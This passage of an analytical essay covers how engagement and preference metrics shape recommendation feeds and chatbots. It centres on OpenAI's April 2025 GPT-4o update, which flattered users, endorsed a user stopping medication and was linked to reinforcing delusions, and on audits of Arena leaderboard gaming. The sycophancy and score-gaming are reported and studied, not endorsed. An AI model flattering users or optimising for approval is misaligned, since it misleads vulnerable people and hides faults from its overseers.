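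In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (2023), Zito, Greaves and colleagues, most of them at Google, looked for a general compromise between speed and accuracy. They used more than 300 past experiments on a large recommendation system whose north-star metric was daily active users. For each of 70 other metrics, they calculated its sensitivity (how often it showed a significant effect) and its correlation with the later value of the north star. The more sensitive metrics tended to correlate less well with it. The early value of the north star itself was the most accurate predictor but the least sensitive.

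They then searched for weighted averages of several metrics that no other weighting could beat on both counts. The proxy they chose gave a significant result 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star in over 500 later experiments. When the long-term north star changed significantly, the proxy detected the change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star, and it never moved significantly in the opposite direction. In other analyses, the proxy and the long-term north star moved significantly in opposite directions in fewer than 1% of experiments.

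That is a good result, but "long-term" here meant the last week of a 30-day experiment, and some effects take longer to appear. Cunningham and colleagues describe a random group of Facebook users whose feed was ranked with fewer terms for quality, such as penalties for clickbait. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered and passed the comparison group's within three months. A proxy trained to predict day 30 could have favoured the clickbait. To check a proxy, Zito and colleagues recommend withholding every launch based on it from a group of users for a long time, which would help catch such reversals.

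### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed ranking to give priority to posts that started conversations between people, as Mosseri (2018), who ran the feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that these conversations would be better for users' well-being than passively watching videos, and that he expected users to spend less time on Facebook. According to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), staff also had a business reason for the change, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and they feared that people might eventually leave.

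The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment. As Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook multiplied the total by 0.5 if the people interacting were connected only by membership in the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Forty substantial comments from strangers arguing under a post were therefore worth 360 points, while 200 likes from friends would be worth 200, assuming no multiplier applied to friends.

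Staff settled the weights in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. A comment's weight therefore depended partly on how well comments kept people posting, which mattered to Facebook whether or not the comments were meaningful. Survey respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Yet the type could change a score thirtyfold, while interactions between strangers reportedly had their scores reduced by only about two-thirds.

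The change worked by the company's main measures. The fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. The two news reports conflict on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz write that it fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 research note in which time spent on the feed had risen. There is less evidence that users benefited as promised. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal test in which the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and a group who had gone six months without it.

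Facebook's data scientists soon worried about what the metric rewarded. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that articles with more negative comments got more clicks. Political parties in several countries also complained. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. These parties had an interest in blaming Facebook, and there is no comparison group to show what they would have posted otherwise. Still, A/B tests on users are badly suited to detecting this kind of harm. If a party writes angrier posts because the ranking rewards them, users in both groups see those posts, and the difference between the groups can stay close to zero.

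The metric also made the problem harder to correct. In tests on political and health posts, removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares had reduced false content, and Facebook had already removed the boost for those subjects. In 2020 a team proposed removing it for other subjects too. According to an internal memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was willing to test the wider change but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Later that year, staff cut the value of the "angry" reaction to zero, after earlier reducing it from five points to 1.5. They had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

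Facebook disputed how much this mattered. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization and that the company had a team to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested several versions before launch and that MSI was no "sea change", because Facebook already counted likes, comments and shares. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of cherry-picking from leaked documents and argued that a company can reject a researcher's proposal because its drawbacks are too great without ignoring the research.

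Clegg has a point about the documents, since outsiders saw only a selection and can't tell how typical the memos were. But he doesn't discuss MSI by name, and the replies to Hagey and Horwitz don't dispute the weights or the memo about Zuckerberg's condition. The case is fairly strong evidence that staff knew of a distortion and that the metric influenced which remedies they could use, but much weaker evidence that MSI made politics angrier.

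### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers outside Twitter, now X, have compared its engagement-based feed with what users say they want. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, so the researchers could compare each person's ratings of the two feeds. Because the study did not randomly assign people to use one feed or the other, it compares the feeds' content rather than the effects of using them for months.

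The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, participants rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but its political tweets 0.18 lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what people wanted in general, but a poor one for the political tweets they wanted, and an average over all tweets would have hidden the difference.

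Asking people directly also had a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by participants' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but much of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

A newer study suggests that the choice of engagement signal matters a lot. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted tended slightly to conflict with them (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched people's values, but replies matched them poorly, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. X has given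 a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, which is close to Facebook's ratio of 30 to one for comments. This weighting may have had a similar effect, but the study had few recorded replies and didn't test the cause experimentally.

### From feeds to chatbots

In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes software for running A/B tests, and appointed Statsig's founder chief technology officer of its applications business. The purchase suggests that OpenAI expected to run many more live experiments. It doesn't show which metrics OpenAI uses, because the software can compare versions on any metric OpenAI chooses.

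Critics of A/B testing for chatbots expect companies to choose retention because it is easier to measure than whether the chatbot helped. A company's own records show every user's return visits, which are closely tied to revenue. To measure help, the company would have to find out what the user was trying to do and whether they succeeded, often days after the conversation. Surveys are a weak substitute. At one platform in Cunningham's workshop, models' predictions of users' survey answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers, and Facebook staff found measures of sentiment too noisy for everyday product decisions. OpenAI tracks how many ChatGPT users come back, and it has used hourly retention to look for faults in Codex, its coding agent.

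A chatbot can raise retention by being more useful, but also by agreeing with people, hiding its uncertainty so that they don't try a rival, or ending each answer with an invitation to continue. An A/B test encourages these habits less strongly than training the model directly on engagement would, but engineers can use the same metric for both. Zito and colleagues, for example, found several signals that correlated with their north star metric but were too narrow for their proxy metric, and added them directly to the recommendation system's machine learning.

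Companies can reply that returning users are good evidence of usefulness, because people can switch to another chatbot in a minute and those who stay presumably get something from it. The older services' experience partly supports this. Participants in the workshop generally believed that many kinds of quality raise long-term retention, and Google earned more by annoying people less. Bing's lesson also applies to chatbots. The number of messages in a conversation is as ambiguous as the number of queries in a session, and how often someone returns is probably a better sign of satisfaction.

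The reply is most convincing for work that users can check. A programmer whose code keeps failing will try another product, but someone who gets confident, wrong medical advice may come back because they were pleased with it. Some good answers also remove the reason to return, as when a chatbot helps a person win an appeal against a parking fine. A lonely person may return every evening whether or not the conversations help. A company could look at these uses separately, since a good average can hide a bad result in one of them, as it did with political tweets.

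Waiting for the long-term result is harder for AI companies than it was for Facebook, where the harm from clickbait took between a month and two years to appear. Few chatbot models stay in service that long, so a company can't easily keep some users on an old one for comparison. It could instead hold one trait constant, for example by giving a small random group a less flattering version of every new model, and check after two years whether more of that group still use the chatbot than other users do.

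## OpenAI's user metrics and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. This is the best-documented case of user metrics affecting a chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI published two explanations, and newspapers later reconstructed the events from interviews. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the *New York Times*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

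### Counting users

ChatGPT began in late 2022 as a hastily built demonstration. Nick Turley, who now runs it, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Some researchers, who were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, objected and asked why it would matter if anybody used the product. Turley had come from consumer technology companies, and his team needed numbers to keep improving ChatGPT. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

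As Turley recalls, those researchers thought usage was irrelevant. Other staff had already argued that pursuing it could be dangerous. In 2020, OpenAI's customers included Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and some users came to depend on their companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found some of its answers disturbing. Some colleagues thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger now says that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She is speaking in hindsight, but staff debated the subject in memos at the time.

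### Training on users' choices

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, *Wall Street Journal*, December 2025) reported that OpenAI had shifted towards training on "user signals", such as one-click feedback, and away from professionals' evaluations of answers.

Much of this data came from side-by-side comparisons, in which ChatGPT displayed two answers and the user picked one. According to Schechner and colleagues, this happened millions of times a day, and staff called the training method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". People who worked on the model said early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered a version anonymously on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes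 between pairs of answers, it did far better than they expected.

The votes may still have reflected a real improvement, since someone who wants help with an email may care about tone and clarity, which a science test doesn't measure. But the leaderboard could not confirm this independently, because it used side-by-side comparisons similar to those OpenAI used to train the model and calculate its internal "win rate". If people tend to pick flattering answers, the training, the win rate and the leaderboard would all reward flattery. One person involved told Schechner and colleagues that training a model to share users' preferences lets a company "max out the score".

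Staff could also see how much GPT-4o contributed to ChatGPT's daily users on internal dashboards, and they heard the figures at company meetings. One person who worked on the model described the effect of training on user signals as a "wow" bump, far more than a small but statistically significant gain. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a *Wall Street Journal* story on the website of the Greek newspaper *To Vima*, adds that people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. Neither story gives the size of the increase, and OpenAI was changing other parts of ChatGPT in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from training on user signals. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them for later updates.

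### How HH won

In late March 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that staff called GG. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025) describes that month's update as more intuitive and collaborative, with more concise answers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the updated model had just reached second place on LM Arena.

For the next update, engineers made many versions with slightly different training recipes. They wanted the model to be better at science and coding, but also to improve in vaguer qualities such as intuition. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company picked the handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety tests, then tried them on some users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

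Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going, and it praised people extravagantly. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway, starting on 24 April and reaching all users the next day.

People complained at once. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes more serious examples, including an answer that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce flattery. On Monday it began restoring GG, the previous version, which took about a day.

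GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The company could not combine an older version's tone with GG's coding ability without training and testing another model, which takes longer than a weekend.

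### Why the test and the public disagreed

HH did well with the users in the A/B test but badly with the public, even though both groups used ChatGPT. The people who complained may have been unusual. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, and a quieter majority may have liked it as much as the test group did. In that case, the A/B test could have measured the average user's preference correctly, and OpenAI would have withdrawn a popular model because it was bad for people or for the company's reputation.

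Another possibility is that people enjoy praise less once they know everyone gets it. In a small test, few users see each other's answers. After the launch, people posted theirs online, and someone whose business plan ChatGPT had called brilliant could see that it had also praised a plan for a soggy cereal café. Flattery may also become tiresome after a week, which a short test would miss. These are guesses, because OpenAI hasn't published how long the test lasted or how the return rate changed after the launch.

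The test was even less suited to finding rare, serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a more flattering model raised this share by half, to 0.105%. An A/B test with 100,000 users per version would then include about 70 such people in one group and 105 in the other. An analyst who counted them would probably notice the difference, which is about 2.6 times its standard error. With 10,000 users per version, the counts would be about 7 and 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

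In either case the daily return rate would hardly change and might even rise slightly, since some of the people who became delusional came back every day for hours. A delusion that takes weeks to develop wouldn't appear in a short test. OpenAI also had no such count at the time. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and material exploiting children, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

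### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, it published a longer review explaining that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch. For each, engineers often tested many small changes separately and then combined them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data.

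Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can together make a model favor flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 10 points below a plain one, and the signals for what users like score it 6 points above, so the plain answer wins by 4. Three changes then each give the flattering answer another 1.5 points. The plain answer still wins by 2.5 points after one change and by 1 point after two, but after all three the flattering answer wins by half a point. A team that tested each change separately would never see the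 order reverse. Reinforcement learning repeats the comparison over a huge number of answers, so even a small advantage can turn into a strong habit.

A test of the combined model could have caught this, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, even though its guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged it. The company had research projects on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet connected them to its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and that OpenAI was working on one before the launch. Without such a test, the teams that compared HH with other candidates could see its advantages on their dashboards but not its main fault, sycophancy.

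OpenAI admitted that launching the update was a mistake. Its managers had to choose between good test results and the doubts of a few expert testers, and they launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". Companies rarely say so directly that they put a metric ahead of people's judgement.

OpenAI and its staff disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The employees who described the Slack channel remember a discussion of sycophancy itself. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never reached the formal test results. The managers who approved the launch may then have seen only a vague complaint about tone, which would be easier to dismiss than a specific fault that OpenAI's own guidelines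 discouraged.

OpenAI's account also leaves out the return rate. It reports that users liked the model, but only the four unnamed employees say that HH brought people back more often, and they don't say how much this mattered compared with users' preference for its answers. None of these accounts describes OpenAI using return visits as a reward signal in training. The evidence suggests that user preferences affected the model through training and that return visits affected it, if at all, through the choice between candidates.

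### Rival explanations

The thumbs signal is the best-known explanation, partly because Hill and Valentino-DeVries state it more firmly than OpenAI did. They write that teams examining HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI also said in its first statement that it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train models, so the April update seems to have increased the role of this feedback rather than introduced it.

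Memory may have made the sycophancy worse for some people, because a chatbot that remembers a user's beliefs across conversations can return to them and mirror them. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory exacerbated the effects of sycophancy, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. That fits fairly well with the public examples, in which people got absurd praise for one-off joke questions, so the flattery apparently didn't require much knowledge of the user. Memory is a more plausible cause of harm among people who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day about the same delusion.

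The system prompt is another possible cause. Willison chose to believe that part of the fix was removing an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", though OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. The company did say that its Sunday-night change to the prompt reduced much of the problem, so the instructions had some influence. But a new prompt can also suppress behavior that came from training. OpenAI replaced the model the next day, which suggests that it didn't consider the prompt change sufficient.

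The April changes can't explain why GG was sycophantic, because OpenAI had already released it at the end of March. Altman and other leaders were receiving strange emails that month from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Some of these emails may have been sent before GG's release and been about an older version. At the time, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) described the flattery as the apparent result of a series of updates.

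A gradual increase in flattery would fit how OpenAI built GPT-4o. Engineers had trained it on users' choices since 2024, and the company tested candidate updates on users before choosing one. Either practice could add a little flattery with each release, as in the earlier example of eight chatbot versions. April's extra feedback signal would then have sped up the existing change and made it noticeable. This seems more likely than a single faulty component, but it is inferred from the order of events. OpenAI could check by running a sycophancy test on the saved versions of GPT-4o, including the candidates that lost to HH. If the losing candidates flattered people as much as HH did, the A/B test wasn't the cause, and the training method they shared probably was.

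### Harm and its causes

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. To Vima reported that a California judge later decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits involving suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and, in at least one case, a killing.

HH could account for only a small part of this, because it was available to all users for just a few days. The lawsuits make broader claims, and Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximise engagement and keep users talking. A complaint is one side's case, not yet tested in court. The reports about dashboards and user signals support the weaker claim that OpenAI rewarded answers people liked and watched how often they returned. They don't show that anybody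 wanted vulnerable users to become dependent.

It is also unclear how often the chatbot caused a crisis. OpenAI and some others consider this an open question, since people who became ill while using ChatGPT might have become ill anyway. Some doctors think a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear can trigger or worsen delusions in those prone to them.

In late 2024, OpenAI researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may use chatbots more. Either way, a company that judges its product by growth would count their visits as a success.

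### OpenAI's defence and promises

OpenAI set out its defence in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The company says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries the same reason and called the company's aim "healthy engagement".

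Return visits are probably a better measure than time spent, as Bing's experience with faulty search results suggests. But if the four employees are right about HH, OpenAI's own test is a counterexample, because HH brought more people back each day and the company decided that it served them badly. OpenAI could answer that the test was too short and that users would eventually have left. It roughly implied this in its first statement, when it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But that answer helps in practice only if the company can know the long-term result before it launches a model.

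OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy or the testers' judgement. This is close to Campbell's rule that managers should distrust a number when experienced staff contradict it. Later sycophancy tests are one way to judge whether the changes worked, but outsiders can't see how often testers have stopped a release.

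GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, is some evidence that the company meant it. It was less effusive and pushed back against delusional ideas, and the experts Hill and Valentino-DeVries consulted considered it safer. Many users disliked its colder tone, and a company that cared only about pleasing people probably wouldn't have released it in that form. But after the complaints, OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, so it still let users' preferences override some of its concerns.

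### The growth goals of late 2025

OpenAI declared a "code orange" twice in 2025. According to Schechner and colleagues, the first, in spring, directed more resources to the sycophancy problem. Executives declared the second in October to speed up ChatGPT's growth. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

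A team can reach that goal in different ways. The number of daily users is roughly the number of weekly users multiplied by the share of days on which they visit. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. If they visited on three days a week on average, about 343 million people would use it on a typical day, and a 5% increase would add 17 million. OpenAI could achieve that by attracting 40 million new weekly users with the same habits, or by getting each existing user to visit on one extra day about every seven weeks. The daily total would be the same whether those extra visits came from people who had found a new use for ChatGPT at work or from people who found it harder to stay away.

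The goal alone is weak evidence of what staff did to reach it. They could have made ChatGPT faster or more reliable, which Schechner and colleagues report was a priority for Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's product business. But Turley's message linked slow growth to the safer model's personality, so staff had reason to think a warmer personality would help growth. That same month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could let people choose a friendlier style.

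Competition then intensified. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, and its new model had overtaken OpenAI's on LM Arena. In early December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that the code red was to last eight weeks and that OpenAI postponed work on advertising, online shopping and, to a lesser extent, AI agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT. Simo described the code red as a way of telling the company what to prioritise and what to put off.

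In the memo, Altman's first priority for improving the chatbot was "better use of user signals", and he gave being at the top of LM Arena as an example of what this should achieve. The same kind of data had helped make GPT-4o popular and sycophantic. Schechner and colleagues write that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. OpenAI said that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and safety systems.

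Using more user feedback need not make a model more flattering if OpenAI also strengthens the signals that discourage flattery, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how much weight each signal gets. OpenAI still emphasises feedback when it describes later models. In 2026, for instance, it wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on problems that benchmarks don't always detect. That feedback could include complaints about flattery as well as requests for more warmth.

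People familiar with the matter told Schechner and colleagues that Simo and the finance chief wanted more resources for ChatGPT, while researchers prioritized more advanced reasoning. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the two aims conflicted. Executives also overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release that month. This doesn't show that the company had broken its promise from May, because the employees reportedly wanted a better model, not necessarily a safer one.

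### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered the warmth and support for creative work that its fans had wanted. To Vima reported, citing people briefed on the decision, that officials also said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models.

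The 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o look less popular than it may have been. Only customers who paid at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a menu for every new conversation. If one user in 20 paid that much, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. And 0.1% of all users could still be hundreds of thousands of people a day. Some users were distraught, including a man who said that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions about the model.

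Some of these users probably did benefit from a chatbot that made them feel understood, so a fault in the metric may not fully explain GPT-4o's popularity. The same quality seems to have harmed other users, and a count of returning users would include both groups. OpenAI eventually retired the model, which some customers loved, but it waited until few people were using it and losing it would have little effect on the company's growth.

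### From users to revenue

During 2026 OpenAI's priorities moved towards paying customers. Simo told employees that "we really have to nail productivity", according to DT Next's *High-wire act*, and executives put resources into Codex, the company's coding product, while building advertising into ChatGPT. In December Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in a memo that weekly users were no longer the most important metric. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg's account of the memo, reports that the new north star is "time-discounted revenue". OpenAI expects to go public in 2027, and its annualized revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below target.

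Time-discounted revenue is the value today of money the company expects to receive later. For a yearly discount rate r, the usual formula is

value = R₀ + R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + …

where R₀ is this year's revenue, R₁ next year's, and so on. In principle this counts the long-term cost of annoying or harming customers. Suppose a change to ChatGPT would bring in an extra $100 million this year but lose $130 million two years later as disappointed subscribers leave. With a discount rate of 10%, the change is worth about −$7 million and the company should reject it. With a rate of 20% it is worth about +$10 million. The published accounts of the memo don't give OpenAI's rate.

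The calculation also works only if somebody predicts the later loss, and Google needed months of experiments to do that for poor ads. Brockman advised staff to plan most projects around shorter periods, such as six months, because "two years is an eternity in AI". A team that looked only six months ahead would count the $100 million but not the $130 million. Brockman made exceptions for some long-term work, including drug development and keeping OpenAI's reasoning models among the best.

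The new metric could make ChatGPT more or less sycophantic. 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Bloomberg story, gives figures of 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 12 users. Business customers also bring in revenue, and a company that buys a coding tool can check whether the code works, which gives OpenAI a reason to value accuracy over charm. Advertising may have the opposite effect, because people who spend more time with a chatbot can see more ads. Subscriptions could have either effect, since people may pay for a useful assistant or an affectionate one. The company still plans to increase its weekly users, according to a person familiar with the matter.

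Brockman called weekly users one of the "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue". Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had defended return visits as evidence that ChatGPT was useful. A user count can be a proxy for both revenue and usefulness, but the difference matters when the two conflict, as they might if a flattering model sold more subscriptions. Brockman also told staff to resist commercial pressures that got in the way of OpenAI's mission. Neither Constantin nor 凤凰网 mentions a guardrail metric that would help staff recognise when those pressures were getting in the way.

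## Audits of leaderboards and retests of benchmark scores

Unlike a company's return rates, a public score can be checked by outsiders, who can study how a leaderboard collects its data or give a model new questions and see whether it does as well as before.

### From votes to a rating

Arena is the leaderboard where an anonymous version of GPT-4o did better than OpenAI's staff expected. It began in 2023 as a university project called Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie.

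Counting wins would be unfair, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A program finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely and converts them to points. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by R points should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−R/400)) of the votes that aren't ties. That is 53% for a lead of 20 points and 64% for a lead of 100. If model A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 ahead of C, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

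This shortcut works only if visitors keep asking similar kinds of questions and a chain of matches connects every model to every other. Neither condition is guaranteed, since the share of questions in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, and models often leave the Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models whose strengths differed between two types of task. When the tasks changed halfway through and one model left at that point, the final ranking was completely different from the one produced when all four stayed.

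Votes can also depend on things other than quality. In May 2026 the organisers began counting votes from a new kind of battle, in which two models take over an existing conversation. They noticed that visitors favoured the answer on the left, and favoured models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes the correction, which adds a term to the formula for each bias:

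log-odds that i beats j = βᵢ − βⱼ + γx.

Here β is the logarithm of a model's strength, x is 1 when the bias helps model i, and γ is the size of the advantage. The program estimates γ along with the strengths, so a model gets no credit for appearing on the left. Organisers can correct for long answers or heavy formatting in the same way, but only after someone has noticed the bias and found a way to measure it.

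### The audit

Singh and colleagues analysed two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers, including Singh, worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Others came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI. They began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of Cohere's models to visitors less often than its commercial rivals, so they had a grievance against the Arena. They disclosed this in the paper.

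Their best-known finding concerns private testing, in which a company could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each scored, and release the one it preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,800 random battles and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed ten models to Google, none to academic labs, and 27 to Meta, all from the month before it released Llama 4. These counts are approximate because models sometimes give wrong answers about their origin. The researchers also found 16 more Meta models on a separate leaderboard for questions about images.

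To see how much private testing helps, the researchers did it themselves with Cohere's models. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

The margins of error were roughly 20 to 25 points each way, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies could easily be due to chance. A company that published the higher score would have gained a few places by luck. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about 2.2 times its standard error, if the margins are the usual 95% intervals. Visitors therefore probably preferred one version, and a company that released it would be giving them the model they liked better.

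The audit also found that some companies received much more data than others. A company that ran its model on its own servers saw every question visitors sent it, while a developer whose model ran elsewhere could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for models from the start-up Reka. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. Old questions are useful because some are asked again. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January.

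To estimate how much training on Arena conversations helps, the researchers trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of these conversations in the training data. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
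|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

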